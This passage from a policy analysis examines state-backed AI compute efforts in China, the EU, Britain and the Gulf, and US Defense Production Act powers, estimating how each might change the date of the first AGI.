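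The rule against changing a model without approval could also burden frontier developers, which now replace their models every few months. A company that sells to the military may have to wait for officials to approve each update, or keep chips running an old model that its other customers no longer use.

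## China's state-directed AI and chip programs

The commission that proposed an American Manhattan Project for AGI had China in mind. China's government already uses most of the methods a state has for advancing AI. It invests in chipmakers and AI companies, subsidizes computing, and tells public bodies which chips to use. It has committed the most money to chips, because American export controls keep Chinese companies from buying the best foreign ones.

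### Funds, plans and rules

The table lists the main measures, with dollar amounts at the late-2026 rate of about 6.7 yuan.

| Measure | Start | Size or target | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Data, Western Compute | 2022 | A national network of data center hubs | Move computing to regions with cheap power |
| Third national chip fund | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($51 billion) | Buy shares in makers of chips, tools and materials |
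| National AI fund | January 2025 | 60 billion yuan ($9 billion) | Buy shares in AI companies |
| Venture guidance fund | March 2025 | About 1 trillion yuan ($149 billion) over 20 years | Draw other investors into AI and other new technologies |
| AI Plus plan | August 2025 | 70% uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, 90% by 2030 | Spread AI through the economy |
| Domestic-chip rule | 2025 | No budget | Make state-funded data centers use Chinese AI chips |
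| Five-year plan | March 2026 | Covers 2026–2030 | Set priorities for ministries and provinces |
| Local subsidies | Varies | Up to half off power bills, vouchers for rented computing | Attract data centers and help small AI companies |

If the chip fund spent its capital over five years, it would invest about $10 billion a year. That is 1% of the private spending that TrendForce forecast for 2026, and the money has to support the whole chip industry, including ordinary chips for cars and appliances. The venture fund's larger figure, a trillion yuan, is a goal that includes money from local governments and private investors.

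Little is public about the AI fund's investments. On October 19, 2026, an industry ministry official said the fund had backed a number of good projects but did not name them or give amounts, according to Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026). One investment became public through its recipient, Kling AI, which makes video-generation software. TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026) reports that the fund joined a $209 million investment in the company.

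Chinese companies spend much more. In February 2025 Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than the chip fund's entire capital. One private company, probably ByteDance, leases a fifth of the country's data center capacity, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). Yicai Global's *China's AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* reports that the AI sector raised more than 300 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, though some of that came from state investors.

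State and private investors often fund the same company. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, raised nearly $16 billion in October 2026, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* lists the state-controlled carriers China Mobile and China Telecom alongside private investors such as Tencent. The round took longer than planned because some investors hesitated over a valuation of about $75 billion, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Considers Doubling Funding Round to $15 Billion* (2026). State-backed investors may therefore have helped DeepSeek reach that valuation. But DeepSeek also turned away funds that pool individuals' money, so it could probably have raised much of the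 sum without the state.

### Why China makes so few AI chips

China's chip shortage starts with lithography, the step in which a machine uses light to print a chip's pattern on a silicon wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and export controls bar China from buying them. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses older machines whose deep ultraviolet (DUV) light has a longer wavelength, so it has to expose the same layer several times to print fine patterns. This is slower and more expensive, and it makes errors more likely. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch AI expects the twofold difference to last through 2030.

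The next problem is yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Defects fall at random, so a larger chip is more likely to contain one. In Epoch AI's example, a process that yields 70% working chips at the size of a small phone chip would yield only 12% at the largest size a machine can print. Huawei, which designs most of China's AI chips, seems to have responded by making them smaller. Its 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, joined two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimeters each, and the new Ascend 950 joins two of about 400. At the defect rate in the example, that change would raise the yield from 18% to 35%. It also makes each chip weaker, since a 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 H100s and a 950 to only about half of one.

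High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit on Chinese AI chip production in 2026. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign memory before American controls on it took effect. That stockpile is running out, and China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only starting to produce its own in quantity. The table shows how Epoch AI expects Huawei to reach 1.5 million chips this year.

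| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile and smuggled memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Only 16% of these chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The smuggling figures are speculative because they are based on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. Together, the 1.5 million chips have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million H100s for the chips Nvidia will produce in 2026.

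More state money should help China produce more memory, but slowly. CXMT may devote 20 times as many wafers to high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2028 as at the end of 2025. Even so, if Huawei relied only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would produce just under a million H100 equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei produces 12–18 million in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

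These limits also weaken the domestic-chip rule. The rule guarantees customers for Huawei, but Huawei can't produce many more chips until it gets more memory. Supply elasticity in the crowding-out formula is therefore close to zero, so in the short run the rule mostly affects which Chinese buyers get the chips. The rule may help more later by giving memory makers a reason to expand.

Looser American export controls could give China far more compute than any of Beijing's programs. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so these exports would provide more than three times Huawei's 2026 output.

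### The effort to build an EUV machine

In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* reported that scientists in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. The secret project had recruited former engineers from Western companies to help reverse-engineer the technology. Asia Times, summarizing the report, adds that the team finished the prototype in early 2025 and that it fills nearly an entire factory floor. Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes involving thousands of engineers. The machine could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

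The Manhattan Project comparison fits China's EUV program better than it fits AGI, because ASML has shown that an EUV machine can work, a functioning chip is a clear test of success, and no Chinese company could have paid for the project by itself. China's weakness is the supply of parts. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, reports that even the leading Chinese DUV machine uses lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML.

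By late 2026 China had made more progress with DUV than with EUV. In July Reuters reported, in a story carried by Euronext, that production of Chinese immersion DUV machines, the most capable kind of DUV, had started. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts production at about five a year, compared with 130 at ASML, and notes that the EUV prototype had not yet produced any chips. Chinese buyers accounted for about 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026, so they still depend heavily on its older machines.

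In October a Shanghai start-up showed an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts, made 90% from Chinese parts. ASML's production machines use several hundred watts, and a weaker source means fewer wafers an hour. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the source is three to five years from mass production. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) is similarly cautious. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and chipmakers did not sell chips made with EUV until 2019. China can copy a finished design, so it should need much less time, but volume production by 2028 seems unlikely.

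### What the chips can do

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows how these limits affect a real site. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power each building can use, then worked out which Huawei chips were available to fill it. They conclude that the site runs about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips, which together match the computing power of 81,000 H100s, though the true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000.

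Horinger is one of the largest AI data centers in China, with about 7% of the estimated computing capacity of Colossus 2. The share is about 5% under the higher estimate for Colossus 2, almost 1.5 million H100 equivalents. According to Epoch AI, a site of Horinger's size would have been the world's largest in August 2024.

Horinger also needs much more power and money per unit of computing than Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its computing equipment at 170 megawatts and its cost at $6.4 billion. That is 2.1 kilowatts and $79,000 per H100 equivalent, compared with about 0.84 kilowatts and $33,000 at Colossus 2.

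The extra electricity is cheap. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives a price of $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions in 2025. At that price, electricity for one H100 equivalent at Horinger would cost about $1,030 a year, not counting cooling. If a local government halves the bill, the owner saves around $500 a year on equipment that cost $79,000. The discount may influence where a company builds, but it can do little to increase China's total compute.

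*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) identifies electricity as the area where China leads. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 24 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds in China, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States, so China is much closer to the United States in buildings and power than in chips. All the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026 were worth about 690,000 H100 equivalents, less than half of what Colossus 2 has today.

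DeepSeek is planning a much larger site with Huawei chips at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* cites reports that the site would have a capacity of about one gigawatt and begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. At Horinger's power use per H100 equivalent, a gigawatt of computing equipment would provide about 480,000 H100 equivalents. Filling the site would take more than half of Huawei's 2026 output.

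On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, and disclosed that these chips already handle substantial customer traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that each stream produced about 138 tokens (pieces of words) a second during a two-hour sample. Running a finished model is easier than training one because the chips don't need to communicate with each other as constantly. When DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

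Running models on Huawei chips can still help training indirectly by freeing Nvidia chips. If DeepSeek used half of its compute to serve customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, moving all that work to additional Huawei chips would double the Nvidia chips available for research. If compute grows fourfold a year, that would save DeepSeek six months. Training on Chinese chips is also becoming more practical. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a report by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is less reliable.

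### How far behind China is

China is much closer to the United States in AI models than in compute. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. RAND's commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted in spring 2025 that China would probably match American models within the year but remain far behind in compute. The prediction about models was somewhat early, but Everlyn and colleagues now place Chinese developers at the frontier, citing open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3.

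*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its 2025 dataset, five times China's share of about 15%. Nvidia's 2026 output is about 26 times Huawei's, but that ratio exaggerates the national gap because China has other chip designers and owns many Nvidia chips. Chinese companies can also rent additional compute abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that American rules do not cap these rentals and that cloud providers do not publish how much Chinese companies rent.

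The seven-month lag is shorter than a fivefold shortage of compute would suggest, since compute growing fourfold a year takes 14 months to increase fivefold. Followers have an easier task because they can skip experiments that the leaders have already shown to be fruitless. A Chinese developer that caught up would lose this advantage.

### What Beijing wants from AI

Some evidence suggests that China's leaders are pursuing AGI. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that state-backed investors have since bought into DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, repeatedly told investors he was committed to AGI. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the chip contest is really about advanced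 AI that requires enormous compute.

Each of these points has another explanation. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", which could describe today's chatbots. Liang's goal is his company's goal, and its investors may just want to profit from its planned stock market listing. The CSIS argument mainly explains why the United States restricts chips, so it is weak evidence of what China's leaders want.

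Other official statements emphasize practical use and self-reliance. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for self-reliant, application-oriented AI development. The AI Plus plan sets targets for how widely people and companies use AI, but not for how capable the best model should be. In its proposals for the 2026–2030 plan, the party promised extraordinary measures to master core technologies such as chips.

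The way China allocates compute also fits this second reading. Its data centers belong to more than 60 operators, and the domestic-chip rule steers state-funded sites toward weaker hardware. A government that expected AGI within two or three years would want its best developers to have the best chips available, and might pool them. China's approach makes sense if the government puts independence from foreign suppliers ahead of speed.

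If China's leaders think AGI is ten or more years away, building a domestic chip industry first could be their way of pursuing it. They might also have a secret AGI project. China's EUV team kept its prototype out of the news for most of a year, but a training project large enough to lead the world would be harder to hide from satellites. The public evidence suggests that China is seeking wide use of AI and technological self-reliance, with AGI as a possible later goal.

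### When catching up would bring AGI sooner

China could catch up without changing the date of the world's first AGI. Suppose an American developer would build it and a Chinese developer would follow seven months later. If Chinese government support saves the Chinese developer five months, the first AGI still arrives on the same date, and China's follows two months later. If it saves nine months, the Chinese developer builds the first AGI, two months before the American developer would have.

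If compute grows fourfold a year, the Chinese developer would need 2.2 times the compute it would otherwise have in order to gain seven months from compute alone. In practice it would need more, because it would have fewer discoveries to copy as it approached the lead. DeepSeek's Ulanqab site might provide that increase, but OpenAI might have 28 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2027, almost 60 times as many as the whole site.

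Chinese state support would matter more if American developers stopped. If they all paused for a year just before reaching AGI and Chinese developers did not, the Chinese developer in the example would finish first, seven months into the pause. Each month that state support had saved that developer would then make the first AGI arrive a month earlier. A war over Taiwan would have a weaker effect because American developers would lose most new chip supplies but keep their existing chips. At its 2026 production rate, Huawei would need about 26 years to match Nvidia's output from 2026 alone.

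Chinese progress can also speed up the leading developers. DeepSeek's newly released software supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips as well as Huawei's, so American companies can use it too. If Chinese research that depended on state support made every developer's compute 5% more effective, AGI could arrive up to 13 days earlier, assuming effective compute grows fourfold a year. The United States might also start a crash program of its own if China began to catch up.

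State investment in Chinese memory plants could also help American developers. Analysts expect CXMT to triple its capacity for ordinary memory by 2030. If phone and car makers buy more from CXMT, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron could use more of their capacity for AI memory.

In other cases, helping China catch up would slow the leaders down. Three million H200s would equal about 13% of the computing power Nvidia is producing in 2026. If Nvidia made them instead of chips for American buyers, Chinese developers would gain compute that the developers most likely to reach AGI first would lose. Smuggled memory has the same effect on a smaller scale.

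The EUV project is unlikely to affect the first AGI unless AGI takes until the 2030s. Even if the machine produces its first chips in 2028, as the government wants, Chinese companies would still have to build more machines, improve yields and find enough memory before those chips could fill large data centers.

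## Public computing and sovereign money in Europe, Britain and the Gulf

European governments worry about depending on American cloud companies, much as China worries about depending on American chips. They also want to give researchers and small firms access to computers they could not afford. The EU and Britain are therefore paying for public AI computing at home. The Gulf states have plenty of money and energy but few leading AI developers, so they mostly back American ones.

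### JUPITER and the AI factories

The EU and its partner countries buy supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). It has deployed 12 so far and oversees 19 "AI factories" attached to such machines. Despite the name, these mainly give start-ups and small companies free support and access to a computer.

JUPITER, at the Jülich research center in Germany, opened in September 2025 and is the most powerful machine in this network. It has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which does roughly as much AI arithmetic as an H100. SpaceDaily puts the cost of developing and running it for several years at €500 million, with the EU and Germany each paying half.

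EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER launching Europe’s exascale era* (2025) gives a speed of up to 80 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which assumes that chips can skip half of the numbers because they are zero. Ordinary training can't use that shortcut. Without it, JUPITER's peak equals that of about 20,000 H100s, fewer than the 24,000 its chip count suggests.

### The gigafactory plan

In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion facility for "AI gigafactories", sites several times larger than JUPITER. The plan has since grown to about €30 billion. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU and its member states would provide about €10 billion and private investors the rest. The whole program would cost $35 billion, about as much as xAI's Colossus 2 had cost by June 2026.

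EuroHPC JU first needed new legal powers, which the Council of the European Union granted in *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026). The regulation took effect on January 20, 2026, and the call for bids opened on July 30. The table shows the terms in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026).

| Terms for each site | Four medium sites | Three large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size in the first phase | 25,000 H100 equivalents | 40,000 |
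| Minimum full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money in the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money, at most | €400 million | €800 million |

The seven sites would have at least 220,000 H100 equivalents in the first phase and 600,000 at full size. Four of the sites have a minimum below the 100,000 cutting-edge chips that news reports often describe at each site, and about 40,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would be enough for a large site.

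Only €1 billion of the EU's €5 billion is firm. The rest depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which governments have not yet agreed on. Member states must at least match the EU's share, so the firm public commitment is about €2 billion, less than one day of the private spending that TrendForce forecast for 2026.

The EU will also pay no more than 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, so a large site could collect its full €1 billion only if that equipment cost €5.9 billion. At the cost per unit of computing of xAI's Colossus 2, the minimum of 100,000 H100 equivalents would cost about €2.8 billion including the buildings, and the EU would pay less than €500 million. To get the full amount, bidders will have to build about twice the minimum or pay much more for their chips than xAI did.

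The public money comes through an offtake agreement, in which a private consortium pays to build the site and the EU and member states then buy computing time from it for five years. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the new law would also have let them help pay for the equipment directly. Buying computing time protects taxpayers if a site never opens. But lenders can rely only on the first-phase contracts, so the guarantee is weakest for the expansion, which needs the most capital.

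Few of these purchases are likely to go toward frontier training. At the large sites, the public buyers will initially use 40% of their computing time for ready-made AI services suited to public offices and small firms. The rest will go to computing and development tools for people who build models. A consortium must try to give public users an undivided block of chips for an exceptionally large training run, but only "on a best-efforts basis".

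### Bids and dates

EuroHPC JU has not selected any sites. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* lists 18 member states that have joined the purchasing agreement. Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain are backing plans for the largest sites (Haeck, 2026, *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*).

The French consortium AION has one of the most ambitious plans. The Next Web's *French companies bid $10bn* describes a 200-megawatt facility with more than 288,000 H100 equivalents, almost three times the minimum for a large site. It would cost about $35,000 per H100 equivalent, close to the $33,000 at Colossus 2. Telefónica leads a Spanish-Portuguese bid for a site at Móra la Nova that would start at 54 megawatts and could grow to 179, according to Lockwood.

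Stan (2026) reports in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* that five companies, including Nokia, want to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. The gigafactory rules allow this if one site has at least 75,000 H100 equivalents. Spreading a gigafactory over several countries makes it easier for their governments to share the cost but harder to do one large training run.

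In October, after receiving no bids, the Commission moved the deadline from November 12 to December 3, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because bidders have little reason to submit weeks early. The second delay is more informative about public finances. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) kept the December date for large sites but gave medium ones until February 4, 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures.

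When the call opened, EuroHPC JU planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites working within 18 months, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The first phase would therefore open in the second half of 2028, and the medium sites may open later. Consortia then have up to a year to expand once new EU money arrives, so the sites seem unlikely to reach full size before 2029. Epoch AI estimates that the world's largest AI data center already had 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024.

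### Britain

Britain has built a smaller machine more quickly. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 GH200 chips, or about 5,400 H100 equivalents. It cost about £225 million and opened in July 2025, about 20 months after the government announced the funding. Academic researchers can apply for time on it.

In January 2025 the British government set a target of expanding public AI research computing at least twentyfold by 2030. Twenty machines like Isambard-AI would provide about 109,000 H100 equivalents, roughly as much as one large gigafactory. The target requires growth of about 1.8-fold a year over five years. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* finds that public AI computing worldwide has grown at the same rate, while private computing has grown 2.7-fold a year, so Britain could meet its target and still fall further behind private developers. The private share of AI computing rose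 from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

The planned national supercomputer in Edinburgh shows how politics can slow such programs. A new government shelved the project in August 2024, then promised up to £750 million for it in June 2025. The machine is meant for science in general, including climate and materials research, so only part of its time would go to AI.

The British government promised its Sovereign AI Unit up to £500 million to support the country's AI companies, partly by investing in them. If the unit spent everything on computing at Colossus 2's cost, it would get about 20,000 H100 equivalents. That is too few to compete on scale, so the unit may do more good by helping a few start-ups with new methods.

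### Gulf money and power for American developers

In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first large project is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt data center that the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. At Colossus 2's energy efficiency, 200 megawatts of computing equipment would equal about 240,000 H100s, more than all seven European gigafactories must have in their first phase.

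The Emirates contribute a large site with power, which is what American developers find hardest to get at home. American companies contribute chips, customers and technical knowledge. The deal also commits the Emirates to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in Abu Dhabi.

Saudi Arabia invests in AI through Humain, a company that its sovereign wealth fund owns. In November 2025, Humain agreed to develop a 500-megawatt data center for xAI. In February 2026, it announced a $3 billion investment in xAI.

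MGX, which Abu Dhabi set up in 2024, is part of the American Stargate project and has bought stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so the three rivals share an investor. It also joined BlackRock, Microsoft, Nvidia and others in a deal to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. Such a purchase transfers existing data centers, so it adds capacity only if the new owners build more than the old ones would have.

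The American government can still stop these projects, because exporting advanced AI chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia requires a US license. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. At 2.5 H100 equivalents per chip, each company's allotment is about 88,000 H100 equivalents, enough to fill a little over a third of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts. Filling the rest would require further licenses, for G42 or for the American companies that use the site. Gulf money alone therefore can't determine how fast this computing capacity grows, and the US can attach conditions to the licenses on security and on who uses the chips.

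The 2026 conflict with Iran showed that Gulf data centers are also vulnerable to attack. On March 1, drones struck two Amazon data centers in the Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. These sites served ordinary cloud customers, so the attacks probably did little harm to frontier developers. But in April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video threatening Stargate UAE. A data center is a large, fixed target full of expensive equipment, and lenders and insurers may now charge more for the risk.

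Even a long delay to the Abu Dhabi campus would have a limited effect on AGI. If OpenAI has about 7 million H100 equivalents, losing the campus's first 200 megawatts entirely would set it back about nine days. The campus would matter more if it grew to 5 gigawatts while American sites still lacked power.

### What each could train

The next table gives each machine 100 days, 40% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, the assumptions used earlier for a national training run. To turn compute into model size, it uses a common rule of thumb from Google DeepMind. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and a model should see about 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute C is then 6 × 20 × N², where N is the number of parameters, so

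N = √(C / 120)

| Machine | H100 equivalents | Training run (FLOP) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 0.6 trillion |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 trillion |
| Medium gigafactory, full size | 75,000 | 5.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 trillion |
| Large gigafactory, full size | 100,000 | 6.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 trillion |
| British 2030 target, as one machine | 109,000 | 7.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 trillion |
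| Stargate UAE, first 200 megawatts | 240,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 trillion |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁸ | 9.2 trillion |

The parameter counts apply to models that use all their parameters for every token. Many current models use only a fraction of them for each token, so they can have many more parameters for the same compute.

Isambard-AI could train a model with almost twice the compute of GPT-4, and JUPITER could train one with about a third of the compute of Grok 4. A large gigafactory of the minimum size could train a model with about a third more compute than Grok 4, roughly four years after Grok 4's release. But a 100-day run on any of the public machines would shut out every other user, which would defeat much of their purpose.

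That purpose calls for a different measure. Suppose a university group has 16 H100 equivalents and a public machine gives it 256. If the group's compute would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, the time gain formula gives a gain of two years. The group could test ideas or check companies' claims that it previously lacked the compute to investigate. JUPITER can serve many such groups, even if it never trains a frontier model.

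Europe's goal of sovereignty also makes sense apart from AGI. A hospital or ministry may need to know that a foreign court can't demand its data. The gigafactory rules therefore require an operator under EU control and keep core operating data inside the EU. But they also let American cloud companies become anchor customers, and anchor customers' services may be exempt from some of the sovereignty conditions. Open Future argues that this could strengthen the companies whose dominance Europe wants to reduce. The exemption probably makes the sites easier to finance but somewhat weakens sovereignty.

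Europe's reliance on American chips also limits its sovereignty. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity* notes that the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure access to chips. Control over a gigafactory's building and data would not help Europe much if an American supplier stopped delivering.

### New capacity or moved chips

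Most of the chips in the European and British machines would otherwise have gone to other buyers. With the elasticities used earlier (0.3 for supply and 1 for private demand), each order raises world output by only 23% of its size. If the gigafactories order 600,000 H100 equivalents that European companies would not have bought anyway, world output rises by about 140,000 and other buyers get 460,000 fewer. Some of those buyers would be frontier developers, but the loss would delay AGI by less than a day if the world's stock of AI compute reaches 180 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027.

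Firm orders placed years ahead would add more capacity, but 80% of the EU's contribution depends on a future budget, so memory makers have little reason to build for it now. EuroHPC JU encourages bidders to use European-designed chips in the second phase. These would compete for the same capacity as everyone else's chips unless they are also made and packaged outside TSMC's crowded lines.

Gulf investment in developers adds less to their computing than one would expect from the amounts. If xAI spent Humain's $3 billion on computing at the same unit cost as Colossus 2, it would get about 91,000 H100 equivalents. xAI had 620,000 at the end of 2025, so if its compute was growing fourfold a year, the addition would put it about five weeks ahead. Other investors could probably have supplied the $3 billion anyway, since xAI's funding round raised $20 billion against a target of $15 billion.

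Gulf electricity is the most likely of these contributions to increase the amount of AI computing in use. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked powered buildings. Suppose a developer has 240,000 H100 equivalents sitting idle and would have to wait a year for an American site. Opening a site in Abu Dhabi now would let it use those chips during that year. If the chips already had a place in Texas, the Abu Dhabi site would add no computing until Texas ran short of space.

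The Emirates have four large nuclear reactors, as well as gas plants built to meet summer demand for air conditioning, so they have spare power for much of the year. New gas plants would help less, because their developers would wait in the same queue for turbines as American ones.

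## Emergency industrial powers and what they could redirect

The Defense Production Act lets the US president make companies accept certain government orders and fill them first, whereas they can turn down a European contract or a Gulf investment. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the act's definition of national defense now includes energy production, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. A president could probably fit AI data centers under that definition.

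### What the act allows

The act originally had seven parts, called titles, and three are still in force.

| Part | What the government can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Title I | Put its orders first, make companies accept them, and allocate materials, services and facilities | The president must consider this necessary or appropriate for national defense |
| Title III | Lend, guarantee loans, buy, promise to buy, and subsidize | Only for "domestic sources", and only with money from Congress |
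| Title VII | Demand information, approve voluntary agreements among companies, and call on volunteer executives | Antitrust protection covers only what companies do under an approved agreement |

President Biden's 2023 executive order used Title VII of the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests, though President Trump later rescinded it. Title VII also allows voluntary agreements between companies, which could matter more to a national project. Antitrust law normally stops competitors from dividing up supplies or coordinating their plans, but companies can use an agreement approved under Title VII as a defense in an antitrust suit. The president must first find that conditions may threaten national defense, and the attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not achieve the same purpose.

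Most of the act expires on December 11, 2026. ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* (2026) reports that September's stopgap spending law extended it to that date. Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) says Congress is likely to pass another stopgap lasting into February or March. Congress could renew the act in the same bill, but renewal isn't automatic, and the act lapsed in October and November 2025. The section on voluntary agreements has no expiry date.

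A House bill would extend the act to 2031 and let presidents use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A committee approved it 41–0 in April. The new condition would do little to stop a president from using Title I for an AGI project, since presidents declare national emergencies easily. Trump declared one over energy in 2025.

### A rated order for turbines

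Suppose the Energy Department wants 5 gigawatts of gas turbines for an AI campus. Once officials have approved the campus as a national defense program, the department can give its order a priority rating of DO or DX. A DO order goes ahead of ordinary commercial orders, and a DX order goes ahead of both.

A manufacturer that normally sells such turbines must accept the order. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites rules that let a company refuse if the buyer won't meet its regular terms or wants something it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A manufacturer that accepts the order passes the rating on to its American suppliers, so parts for the campus also come first.

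Based on GE Vernova's 2025 figures, a manufacturer that makes 20 gigawatts of turbines a year has 80 gigawatts on order, so a new customer would ordinarily wait four years. A priority-rated order for a 5-gigawatt campus would instead take the next three months of production and delay every customer already in the queue by three months. The campus would get its turbines four years earlier, a gain of 20 gigawatt-years, which equals the total loss to the other customers from receiving their 80 gigawatts three months late.

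The manufacturer still produces about 20 gigawatts of turbines that year. The rating might raise output slightly by getting it parts that jet-engine makers also want, but it can't get a new factory built in that time. If half of the delayed turbines were meant for other AI data centers, the net gain for AI would be 10 gigawatt-years, taken from homes and other businesses. Half-finished turbines may also not suit the campus, which would then have to wait longer.

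The act protects the manufacturer from liability for the late deliveries, so its other customers bear much of the harm. During the pandemic, for example, government-ordered vaccine production at the contract manufacturer Catalent interrupted supplies of Tepezza, a drug for thyroid eye disease, for several months.

A priority rating helps more when a small part is delaying a large project. If a campus with billions of dollars' worth of chips is waiting for one transformer, moving that order to the front of a 128-week queue lets all the chips run and delays other buyers only slightly. The Manhattan Project used its top rating in much the same way.

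### Chips and factories abroad

The government could also place a rated order with Nvidia. Nvidia will produce chips equal to about 23 million H100s in 2026, so an order for 5 million H100 equivalents would take about 11 weeks of output. If OpenAI got all of them on top of the 7 million it may have now, it would be between four and five months ahead, according to the time gain formula. But other buyers, including other frontier developers, would get 5 million fewer.

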